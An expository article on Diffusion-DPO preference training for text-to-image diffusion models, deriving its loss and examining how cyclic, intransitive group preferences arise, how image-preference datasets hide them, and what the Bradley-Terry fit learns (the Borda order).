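# Training diffusion image models on pairwise preferences when group taste is not transitive

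## How is an image generator trained on choices between two images?

Text-to-image generators turn written prompts into pictures. Many are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. They first learn from very large collections of captioned images. Developers then often adjust them towards what people like, which they usually find out by showing people two images for the same prompt and asking them to pick one.

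Diffusion-DPO, which much of the published work on this second stage uses or modifies, comes from language-model training. It assumes that each image has a single hidden score and treats every choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. Choices pooled from a group can break that assumption. A majority may prefer image A to image B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

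### Adding noise and predicting it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion models the form on which later image generators build. Training takes a clean image $x_0$ and adds random noise to it in $T$ small steps (1,000 in their experiments), until almost nothing of the image remains. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

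$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with as many entries as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A neural network with weights $\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise draws:

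$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since either can be calculated from the other and $x_t$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise it estimates, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches step zero.

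Preference training uses the squared error as an approximate stand-in for the probability that the model assigns to an image. Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on this probability for training images. With the right weight on each step, the denoising errors add up to an upper bound on the image's negative log-probability, so small errors on an image go with a high probability of producing it. The plain squared error tracks probability only loosely, since Ho and colleagues dropped those weights to get better pictures. On a standard set of small photographs, their measure of distance from real images (lower is better) fell from 13.51 with the weighted bound to 3.17 with the plain squared error, although the weighted bound gave slightly better likelihoods.

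### From choices to a hidden score

Each item of preference data is a preference pair, which consists of two images for the same prompt and a label marking the one the viewer preferred. The preferred image, or winner, is denoted $x^w$, and the loser $x^l$. The label doesn't record how strongly the viewer preferred the winner, or why.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked with text rather than images, but the same mathematics applies. Like most earlier work on training language models from human feedback, theirs starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a score $r$ and makes the chance of a win depend on scores alone:

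$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,x_1)}}{e^{r(c,x_1)} + e^{r(c,x_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An image that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

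This step introduces the single hidden score, $r$. Rafailov and colleagues write that the preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model", and the rest of the derivation follows from that assumption by algebra.

Given scores, what should the generator do with them? Seen as a probability distribution over images for each prompt, the generator under training is called the policy, $p_\theta$. Simply maximising the score would push it towards whatever images happen to score highest, including odd ones on which the scores are unreliable, and would cost it variety. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

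$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big(r(c,x)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over images the policy generates, of $\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

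### Direct preference optimisation

Before 2023, the standard way to train language models on pairwise preferences was to fit a separate network to predict $r$ from the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score. Rafailov and colleagues showed in three steps that a single loss can replace both stages.

Start with the best possible policy. A little rearranging turns the objective above into $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \Vert p^*)$, where

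$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

and $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Since a divergence is never negative, the maximum lies where $p_\theta = p^*$. The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high scores: each extra $\beta$ of score multiplies an image's probability, relative to the reference, by a further factor of $e$, about 2.7.

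That formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(c)$ means summing over every possible output. But it can be solved for the score instead:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

An image's score is the sum of two terms. The first is a log-ratio that measures how much more likely the ideal policy is than the reference model to make the image. The second depends only on the prompt.

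Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both images share the prompt, so the $Z(c)$ terms cancel. What remains is a probability of each human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model, and training consists of making the recorded choices as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

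averaged over the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters: a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate score network in its loss, and uses the log-ratio as the score instead. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio can represent any scoring that the Bradley-Terry model allows, up to a constant per prompt. But the log-ratio is still one number per image, so direct preference optimisation can no more express a circle of preferences than a score network could.

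### What changes for diffusion

The loss depends on the probability of a finished output. For a language model, this is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy images, and the image's probability is the total over all of them, which nobody can compute.

In 2023 Bram Wallace and colleagues proposed a way round this, called Diffusion-DPO. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version of the derivation. It first moves the score and the penalty from the finished image to the whole denoising path, whose probability is a product of known steps. The resulting loss contains, inside the logistic function, an average over the paths that could have led to each image, which still takes too much computation. Because $-\log\sigma$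 is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside, but training then minimises an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself. The derivation next replaces the model's own denoising paths with the noising process, which is easy to sample by adding noise to the image. The log-ratio for each step then reduces to a difference between two squared errors, and training uses one randomly drawn step in place of all $T$.

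For a single image at step $t$, define the gain of the policy over the reference model as

$$g_t(x) = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

It is positive when the policy denoises the image better than the frozen starting model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\lambda(t)\,\big(g_t(x^w) - g_t(x^l)\big)\Big)$$

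averaged over pairs, steps and noise draws. Here $g_t(x^w)$ measures how far the policy has improved on the winner and $g_t(x^l)$ does the same for the loser. Their difference, the margin, plays the part of the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The factor $T$ appears because one step represents all of them, and $\lambda(t)$ is a weight on the step, which earlier implementations, according to Kang and colleagues, treated as a constant. The coefficient $\beta$ still carries the penalty for straying: the larger it is, the smaller the change in denoising error that suffices to satisfy the loss.

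In an example training pair, a viewer has chosen image A over image B. The training program picks a random timestep, adds the corresponding amount of noise to both images, and runs the reference model and the policy on each noisy image.

| Image | Reference model's error | Policy's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.120 | 0.110 | +0.010 |
| B (not preferred) | 0.150 | 0.154 | −0.004 |

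The margin is 0.010 − (−0.004) = 0.014. If $\beta T\lambda(t)$ is 100, the logistic function maps 1.4 to 0.80, so the policy's implied probability for the viewer's choice is 80% and the loss is −log 0.80, or about 0.22. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both gains were zero, the implied probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69. The weight on this pair's gradient has since fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 of its maximum.

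The loss depends only on the difference between the gains. If the policy's errors had been 0.125 on A and 0.169 on B, it would have been worse than the reference model on both images, but the margin would still be 0.014 and the loss would be the same. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) documents training runs in which the error on preferred images kept rising while the margin improved, and the pictures became increasingly oversaturated and distorted.

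### The 2023 experiment and later use

Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available generator, on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated images. They then generated images with the original and tuned models for two sets of test prompts, one of 1,632 and one of 800. For each pair of images, five people chose which they preferred overall, which looked better and which fit the prompt better, and the majority decided. *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences*, Salesforce's summary of the work, reports that the tuned model won about two-thirds of the time.

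Taking the majority vote of five raters makes a modest lead look larger. If each rater had independently favoured the tuned model with a probability of 59% on every prompt, the model would have won about two-thirds of the majority votes. The result shows a clear improvement, but it does not mean that two-thirds of individual judgements favoured the new model.

The comparisons with closed systems were closer. Untuned SDXL won 42% of comparisons with Midjourney 5.1, a commercial generator, on 346 prompts. The tuned version won 51%, which is a tie at that sample size. Against Emu, a generator from Meta, tuning raised SDXL's win rate from 39% to 46% on 200 prompts. Salesforce cautions that these were not like-for-like tests, because the closed systems' training data was unknown. The results are from 2023, and the models are now dated.

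Whether learning from both images works better than ordinary training on the preferred ones alone depends on the starting model. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) notes that the Pick-a-Pic images came from a test version of SDXL and from a model called Dreamlike, both much better than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. For that older model, training on the preferred images alone works very well. Kang and colleagues compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original, using scorers, which are models trained to predict human approval of an image as a number. On the scorer HPSv2, images from Diffusion-DPO beat the original's 72% of the time on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, while images from plain training on the preferred images did so 84% of the time. On SDXL the order reverses. *InPO* (2025) reports that plain training makes SDXL markedly worse because the preferred images are poorer than what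 it already produces. Diffusion-DPO improves both models, since a comparison can teach a model something even when both images are worse than its own.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly use Diffusion-DPO as a starting point for variants and as the baseline to beat. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, call it a standard basis for preference training on a fixed set of pairs. They object that it spreads each choice evenly over the whole image and all noise levels, even though the reason for the choice may be a small detail, such as a legible number on a robot's chest. They reweight the loss to correct this, and raters in a blind study preferred the results to those of Diffusion-DPO in 63% to 71% of comparisons. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, address the cost of human labels by combining a small set of them with a larger set from other AI models. They also list extensions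 of the method to video, 3D generation and inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture).

Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), connects image and noise along a straight line, and its network predicts a direction of travel rather than the noise. The paper shows that the training loss can be rewritten as a weighted noise-prediction error, so the construction above carries over with little change. *Linear-DPO* (2026) applies a variant of that construction to a model of this family. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same target, the tilted distribution $p^*$ derived above, but trains a small auxiliary network to steer a frozen diffusion model towards it.

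None of these changes alters the assumption about scores. Xu and colleagues observe that every loss in this family still uses each pair through one scalar comparison between two images.

### One score and many viewers

The training set pools many people's choices, and the loss has no variable for who made which choice. For example, suppose 100 viewers rank three images for the same prompt from best to worst. Twenty rank them A, B, C; forty rank them B, C, A; and forty rank them C, A, B. Each viewer is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 60 to 40, and C to A by 80 to 20.

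Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The first result therefore puts A ahead of B by 0.41, and the second puts B ahead of C by the same amount. Adding the gaps puts A ahead of C by 0.81, which implies that 69% of viewers prefer A to C, but only 20% do. No three scores can fit all three win rates, so training on these pairs results in a compromise between them.

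Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, has terms for this situation. A preference is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A cycle is a set of options in which every option loses to another, so no ranking fits all the comparisons. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, and these three images have none. An option's Borda score is its average win rate against the others. It orders the options exactly as their average rank does, and it exists even when there is a cycle.

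## How do cycles in taste arise, and have they been measured for images?

A cycle can come from disagreement between people, from the way one person weighs several criteria, or from random error. The cause matters for training because random errors average out with more data, while real differences in taste do not. To find a cycle, researchers need judgments on all three pairs among three images. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset Wallace and colleagues used to train their Diffusion-DPO model, contains almost no such triples.

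### Counting the votes

The table breaks down the votes of the 100 viewers by their rankings of images A, B and C.

| Ranking, best to worst | Viewers | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 40 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 40 | A | C | C |
| Result | 100 | A, 60–40 | B, 60–40 | C, 80–20 |

The cycle appears only in the totals, because a different majority decides each comparison. A beats B with the votes of viewers who rank A or C first, B beats C with the votes of those who rank A or B first, and C beats A with the votes of those who rank B or C first.

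Every viewer in this example agrees with the majority in exactly two of the three contests. Nobody with a ranking can agree with all three majorities, because together they form a cycle. So if everyone has a ranking, the three winning percentages in a cycle can add up to at most 200, which is the total in this example (60 + 60 + 80). A cycle with a total above 200 would prove that some individuals' own choices were cyclic.

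Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a matching case in an appendix. They are concerned with language models, but nothing in the argument depends on text. Three people score three responses, and each prefers whichever response has the higher score:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
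| Response 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, persons 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and persons 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. Each majority is two-thirds, so the three percentages also add up to 200.

A group can disagree without producing a cycle. If its members hold only two different rankings, the ranking with more supporters wins every contest. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles are also impossible when the images lie along one scale, say from plain to ornate, and each viewer likes an image less the further it is from their ideal. With three images on such a scale, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the example, 20 viewers rank C last, 40 rank A last and 40 rank B last, so the viewers must differ in more than how ornate they like their images.

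### One person, several criteria

The nine scores in the table above could also be one person's ratings of three images (the rows) on three criteria (the columns), such as detail, colour and fit to the prompt. If that person always picks the image that scores higher on more criteria, their choices will form a cycle. Comparing total scores instead would prevent a cycle, because each image then has a single number. (Here every total is 15, so the person would be indifferent.) The same ratings can therefore lead to cyclic preferences or not, depending on how the person combines the criteria.

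The mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment of this kind in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off; Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beat Y by 39 to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29. Seventeen students individually chose in this circle, each time picking the partner who was ahead on two of the three criteria. The group totals alone show that some students must have done so, because the winning percentages add up to 208, and the maximum is 200 if everyone has a consistent ranking.

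In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that small differences can have a similar effect. He offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in 25-cent steps from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out, so some students chose the larger prize. When the same students compared the two ends of the set, the difference in chances was obvious and they chose the better chance, completing a cycle. Tversky presented each pair 20 times, so a single slip could not explain the pattern. But he had picked his eight participants from 18 candidates because they had shown the tendency in a preliminary session, so his results show that such cycles can be stable in some people, but not how common they are.

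A viewer could judge images the same way, by composition when two images look about equally sharp and by sharpness when one is clearly sharper. Researchers disagree about how often people in general choose this way. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) lists several studies since Tversky's that report intransitive choices, the latest from 2021, and two, from 1985 and 1992, that question how common such choices are. It concludes that intransitivity keeps turning up in experiments.

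Two papers on language models deliberately construct cycles from criteria. Both start from UltraFeedback, a set of responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) assembles four sets of 216 to 363 cases in which the deciding criterion changes from one pair of responses to the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses much the same method, and in some cases adds a fourth response that beats the other three on all the chosen criteria. Such data can test whether a model can represent a cycle, but can't show how often cycles occur, because the researchers chose the criterion for each pair. In one recipe from the 2024 paper, which needs only two criteria, C beats A and A beats B on honesty, while B beats C on helpfulness. This recipe produces a cycle whenever two criteria disagree about a pair and a third response falls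 between that pair on one of them.

### Errors that look like cycles

People also choose inconsistently because they are tired, careless or unable to see much difference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard choice theory, each option has a fixed score, but a person perceives that score plus a random disturbance and picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the disturbances follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

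The formula doesn't specify whether the disturbance is fixed for each viewer or redrawn for every comparison. If each viewer draws one disturbance per image and keeps it, as a lasting personal taste, then every viewer has a ranking. If the disturbance changes with every comparison, one viewer can easily choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though each image has a single underlying score. The probability for any one pair is the same in both cases.

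When random noise is drawn anew for each comparison, cycles often appear by chance among images with similar scores. If three images have equal scores, each of the three pairwise choices is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so one triple in four looks cyclic. If images next to each other in the ranking differ by 0.41 points, the gap that produces a 60% win rate, the share is still 22%. With gaps of 2 points, it drops to about 3%. A researcher can therefore learn little about taste from a raw count of cycles without also knowing how close the images' scores are.

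The direction of the circles is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions are equally likely whatever the scores:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

The score of each image appears once in the numerator on each side, and the denominators are the same. In the running example, though, the two sides are far apart. If a different randomly chosen viewer judges each of the three pairs, the chance of seeing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 28.8%. The chance of the reverse circle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 3.2%. Together they come to 32%, not much more than the 25% that coin tosses would give, but one direction is nine times as common as the other. Random error around a single score for each image would not produce that imbalance. Detecting the imbalance takes many judgments of the same three images, because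 a single circular triple has a direction even when it arises by chance.

The score gaps show the same imbalance. They should sum to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, but they sum to 0.41 + 0.41 + 1.39, or about 2.20, the logarithm of nine. Singh and Davidov generalise this idea by splitting any set of preference strengths into a part that one score per item can explain and a cyclic part, and they develop a way to recover the cyclic part from noisy data.

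Under their split, a group can also have a circular component without having a cycle. Suppose that A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and A beats C by only 55 to 45. The ranking A, B, C fits all three results, but Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two predict that 84% of viewers will prefer A to C, not 55%. A count of cycles would miss this group, although the Bradley-Terry assumption fails for it too. The frequency of cycles is therefore a lower bound on how often a single score misdescribes group taste.

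Standard training doesn't make any of these distinctions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared truth. That is reasonable when the conflicts come from lapses of attention. When annotators want different things, though, the statistical estimate becomes a group decision, made by a voting rule that nobody openly chose.

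### How often theory expects a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate by calculation how often group preferences form cycles. They assume that every person has a strict ranking, which rules out momentary errors and cycles within one person's preferences, so all the cycles they count come from disagreement between people.

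They first prove that, when no contest is tied, a set of scores can match the direction of every majority if and only if there is no cycle. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's, since the scores only have to rank the majority's favourite higher. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to find out whether a cycle exists.

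Three options can be ranked in six ways. The researchers drew random ways of dividing a population among the six rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. The figure is similar in the smallest possible case, where each of three people picks a ranking at random and 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. When a group holds only the three rankings in the running example, their condition for a cycle is that each ranking has the support of less than half the group. The example meets this condition because its largest camps have 40%.

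The figures change dramatically as the number of options grows. With at least three people and $n$ options, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches certainty quickly. The simplest version of this theorem assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any ranking, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be unrealistic. A more general version uses the Luce model, in which every option has a positive weight. A person picks a favourite with a probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next best from the remaining options in the same way, and so on down the list. The weights must stay between fixed bounds, and everyone draws independently from the same ones.

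Those assumptions limit what the theorem implies about public taste. In the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen person ranks option $i$ above option $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of option $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log\lambda$ as the score. The majority in a large enough population will therefore order any fixed set of images without a cycle, provided their weights differ. The theorem's cycles arise in a panel of fixed size because its majority can go either way on a close pair, and a long list of options contains many close pairs. The result is best read as a warning about small panels that judge many images. It does not establish that the public has cyclic taste, although Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real data.

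Small panels can also miss a cycle that exists in the population. Suppose a researcher draws viewers at random from a very large population divided in the same proportions as the example, and each viewer ranks all three images. A panel of three will show a majority cycle only 19% of the time, because it must include one viewer with each ranking. The figure rises to 31% with five viewers and 69% with 25. In most of the remaining cases, one of the 40% camps happens to hold a majority of the panel, and its ranking looks like the taste of the whole group.

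### What the image collections can reveal

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web app. A user types a prompt and sees two images, then picks one or declares a tie. The app keeps the winner on the screen and replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt.

The procedure gives users a reason to keep choosing, since the surviving image tends to improve, but it practically rules out complete triples, in which all three pairs are compared. Suppose a user picks A over B, and C replaces B. If the user then picks C over A, a preference for B over C would complete a cycle, but the app never shows those two images together. Each round compares one new image with the current winner. After $k$ rounds the user has seen $k+1$ images and made $k$ comparisons, which connect the images in a tree with no loops. Another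 user who types the same prompt gets newly generated images.

A second obstacle to finding group cycles in Pick-a-Pic is that only the user who wrote a prompt judges its images. The training set that Kirstain and colleagues used contains 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, or about 16 comparisons per prompt. *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts in the second version. Collecting more data this way would still give only one person's view of each image. Different users' tastes are combined only in the trained model, which has to generalise from one user's pictures of castles to another's.

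The collection records which anonymous user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to gather each person's choices and fits personal preferences for the 631 most active users. This makes it possible to look for groups of viewers with different tastes, which a later section takes up, but not to determine whether their combined preferences would form a cycle over any particular images.

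An earlier collection, from *Human Preference Score* (2023), has a similar gap. Its choices come from a Discord channel where a bot answered each prompt with several images and the user chose one. Of the 25,205 prompts, 23,722 had four images. Choosing one image out of four implies that it beats the other three, but leaves their order unknown. All the implied comparisons involve the winner, so again no three images have all three of their pairs compared.

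HPDv2, the collection behind the scorer HPSv2, has the opposite problem. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which documents the collection, lists 789,090 comparisons, 433,760 images and 107,515 prompts, an average of four images and just over seven comparisons per prompt. (*FestDPO* gives about 798,000 choices and counts the 434,000 items as image pairs.) Four images form only six pairs, so many triples of images should have all three pairs compared. But the paper also reports that the collectors did not track which annotator made each choice. If the pooled labels contain a cycle, nobody can tell whether one person contradicted himself or several people disagreed.

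Collecting preferences as rankings can also hide cycles. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often collect a ranking of several outputs and convert it into pairs. The data for ImageReward, another scorer from 2023, came from annotators who ranked between four and nine images per prompt. Such data contain many complete triples, but a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Someone who would have picked A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons has to break that cycle to rank the three images, so it doesn't appear in the resulting pairs. If only one person ranks each set, the pairs within a set are transitive by construction, and the absence of cycles is not evidence that taste is transitive. If many people rank the same set, researchers can still look for cycles that arise from combining their rankings, as in the running example, but not for cycles within one person's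 preferences.

The dataset in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) may be the most suitable for counting cycles. It has 918,315 pairs drawn from 607,541 images and 66,389 prompts, and three people judged each pair on four dimensions. Each prompt therefore has roughly nine images and 14 of the 36 possible pairs. If the pairs were chosen at random, each prompt would have about five triples of images in which all three pairs were judged, or more than 300,000 across the dataset. The separate dimensions could also show whether a cycle arises because the deciding criterion changes between pairs. With only three judges per pair, individual verdicts would be unreliable, but the large number of triples would partly compensate.

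### What agreement between viewers can and cannot show

Annotator agreement is easier to measure than cycles. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they call expert annotators, to judge pairs that users had already judged. The annotators matched the users' choices 68.0% of the time. Random guessing scored 56.8%, which is above 50% because of how the measure counts ties, so the annotators were about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Their own scorer, PickScore, reached 70.5%.

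The modest figure has several possible explanations. People may like different things, or the two images may be so similar that the choice is nearly arbitrary. Kirstain and colleagues also stress that the outsiders did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The figure therefore does not measure how often two ordinary viewers, each judging for themselves, would agree.

Even a perfect measure of agreement would not detect a cycle, because agreement depends on how lopsided each vote is, not on which option wins. In the running example, two randomly chosen viewers agree about A and B 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), about B and C 52% of the time, and about C and A 68% of the time. If only the last result were reversed, so that A beat C by 80 to 20, the cycle would disappear but all three agreement rates would stay the same.

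### Counts of circular choices

Methods for counting cycles are old. Singh and Davidov trace them to a 1940 paper by Kendall and Smith, who introduced a coefficient of consistency based on circular triads, or triples in which each item beats one of the others. Counting the triads doesn't require checking every triple. If someone compares all pairs among $n$ items and item $i$ wins $p_i$ times, the number of circular triads is

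$$c = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(p_i - \frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2$$

For any viewer in the example, the three images win two, one and no comparisons, so the formula gives 0 circles. In the majority votes, each image wins once, so the formula gives 1. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of the number of circles to the largest possible number, so a coefficient of 1 means perfect consistency. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where map readers prefer labels, computes the coefficient for each participant, using software that also gives the number of circles expected from random choices.

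*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), in which people compared the apparent distance of virtual objects, cautions that inconsistency is frequent when the items are similar and the judgment is hard. It also distinguishes consistency from agreement, because a group of people can all make the same circular choices.

In research on picture quality, a circle can count as a sign of an unreliable participant. *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance* (2023) compares compressed images and uses each viewer's number of circles to detect and remove outliers. That makes sense for judging which compression method does less visible damage. Using the same filter in a study of taste would remove people like May's 17 students along with careless participants, and the remaining data would seem more transitive than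 the viewers were.

How often human choices between generated images form a cycle remains unknown, and none of these works reports it. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) give intransitive taste as the main reason for their replacement for Diffusion-DPO. Their premise is plausible, but they support it with rock, paper, scissors and earlier work on human decisions, then train on Pick-a-Pic, whose collection procedure hides cycles within a prompt.

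Votes between whole image generators come closest to a direct test of whether taste in images is cyclic. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines such votes from TigerLab, a public collection. Playground v2.5 beats every other generator selected for the analysis, making it a Condorcet winner, and a single ranking fits all the majorities. The text and video models in the paper also include Condorcet winners, but no single ranking fits all the majorities in either group.

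The absence of a cycle between generators is weak evidence against cycles between images, since averaging over many prompts can hide them. Generators can also form a cycle when their outputs have a perfect ranking, as Munos and colleagues show with three generators that output numbers, where the higher number always wins. The first outputs 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five cases out of nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first by the same margin.

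*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured cycle rates for AI judges of text. Several language models compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, taken from part of the RewardBench2 benchmark, and picked the better response in each pair. A sample counted as conflicted if a judge's verdicts on it contained at least one cycle. The rate averaged 4.9% and reached 6.7% for the worst judge, Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate but poor accuracy, so a consistent judge is not necessarily a good one. The rate also tends to rise with the number of responses per sample, which makes it hard to compare across studies. For comparison, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair among four responses would produce a cycle in 62.5% of samples.

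These figures are indirect evidence at best. They concern text, and the benchmark has right answers, whereas much of what people like in a picture is a matter of taste. They also measure how often a single judge contradicts itself, not disagreement like that between the 100 viewers. A group of human viewers could form cycles either more or less often than these judges do.

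## What does the standard loss learn when group taste is cyclic?

No set of scores can fit a cycle, but minimising the loss still gives each image a score. If every pair appears equally often, these scores rank the images by Borda score, or average win rate.

### The condition for the best fit

Suppose viewers supply unlimited labels for a few images of the same prompt, and each image may have any score. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of viewers who prefer image $i$ to image $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

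$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big(P_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (1-P_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big)$$

The derivative of one pair's term with respect to the gap $r_i-r_j$ is $w_{ij}\big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-P_{ij}\big)$, the predicted win rate minus the observed one, times the pair's weight. Raising $r_i$ widens the gap to every opponent at once, so the derivative for one image adds these differences up. At the minimum the sum is zero for each image:

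$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,P_{ij}$$

Each image's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins, with each pair counted as often as viewers saw it. Only the totals have to match, so a fit can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors cancel for each image.

If all pairs have the same weight, the weights cancel. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each image also drew with itself, turns the left side into $f(r_i)$, where $f(t)=\sum_k \sigma(t-r_k)$ is the same function for every image and increases with $t$. An image with more observed wins therefore has a higher score $r_i$. Dividing the wins by the number of opponents gives the Borda score, so the fitted order is the Borda order.

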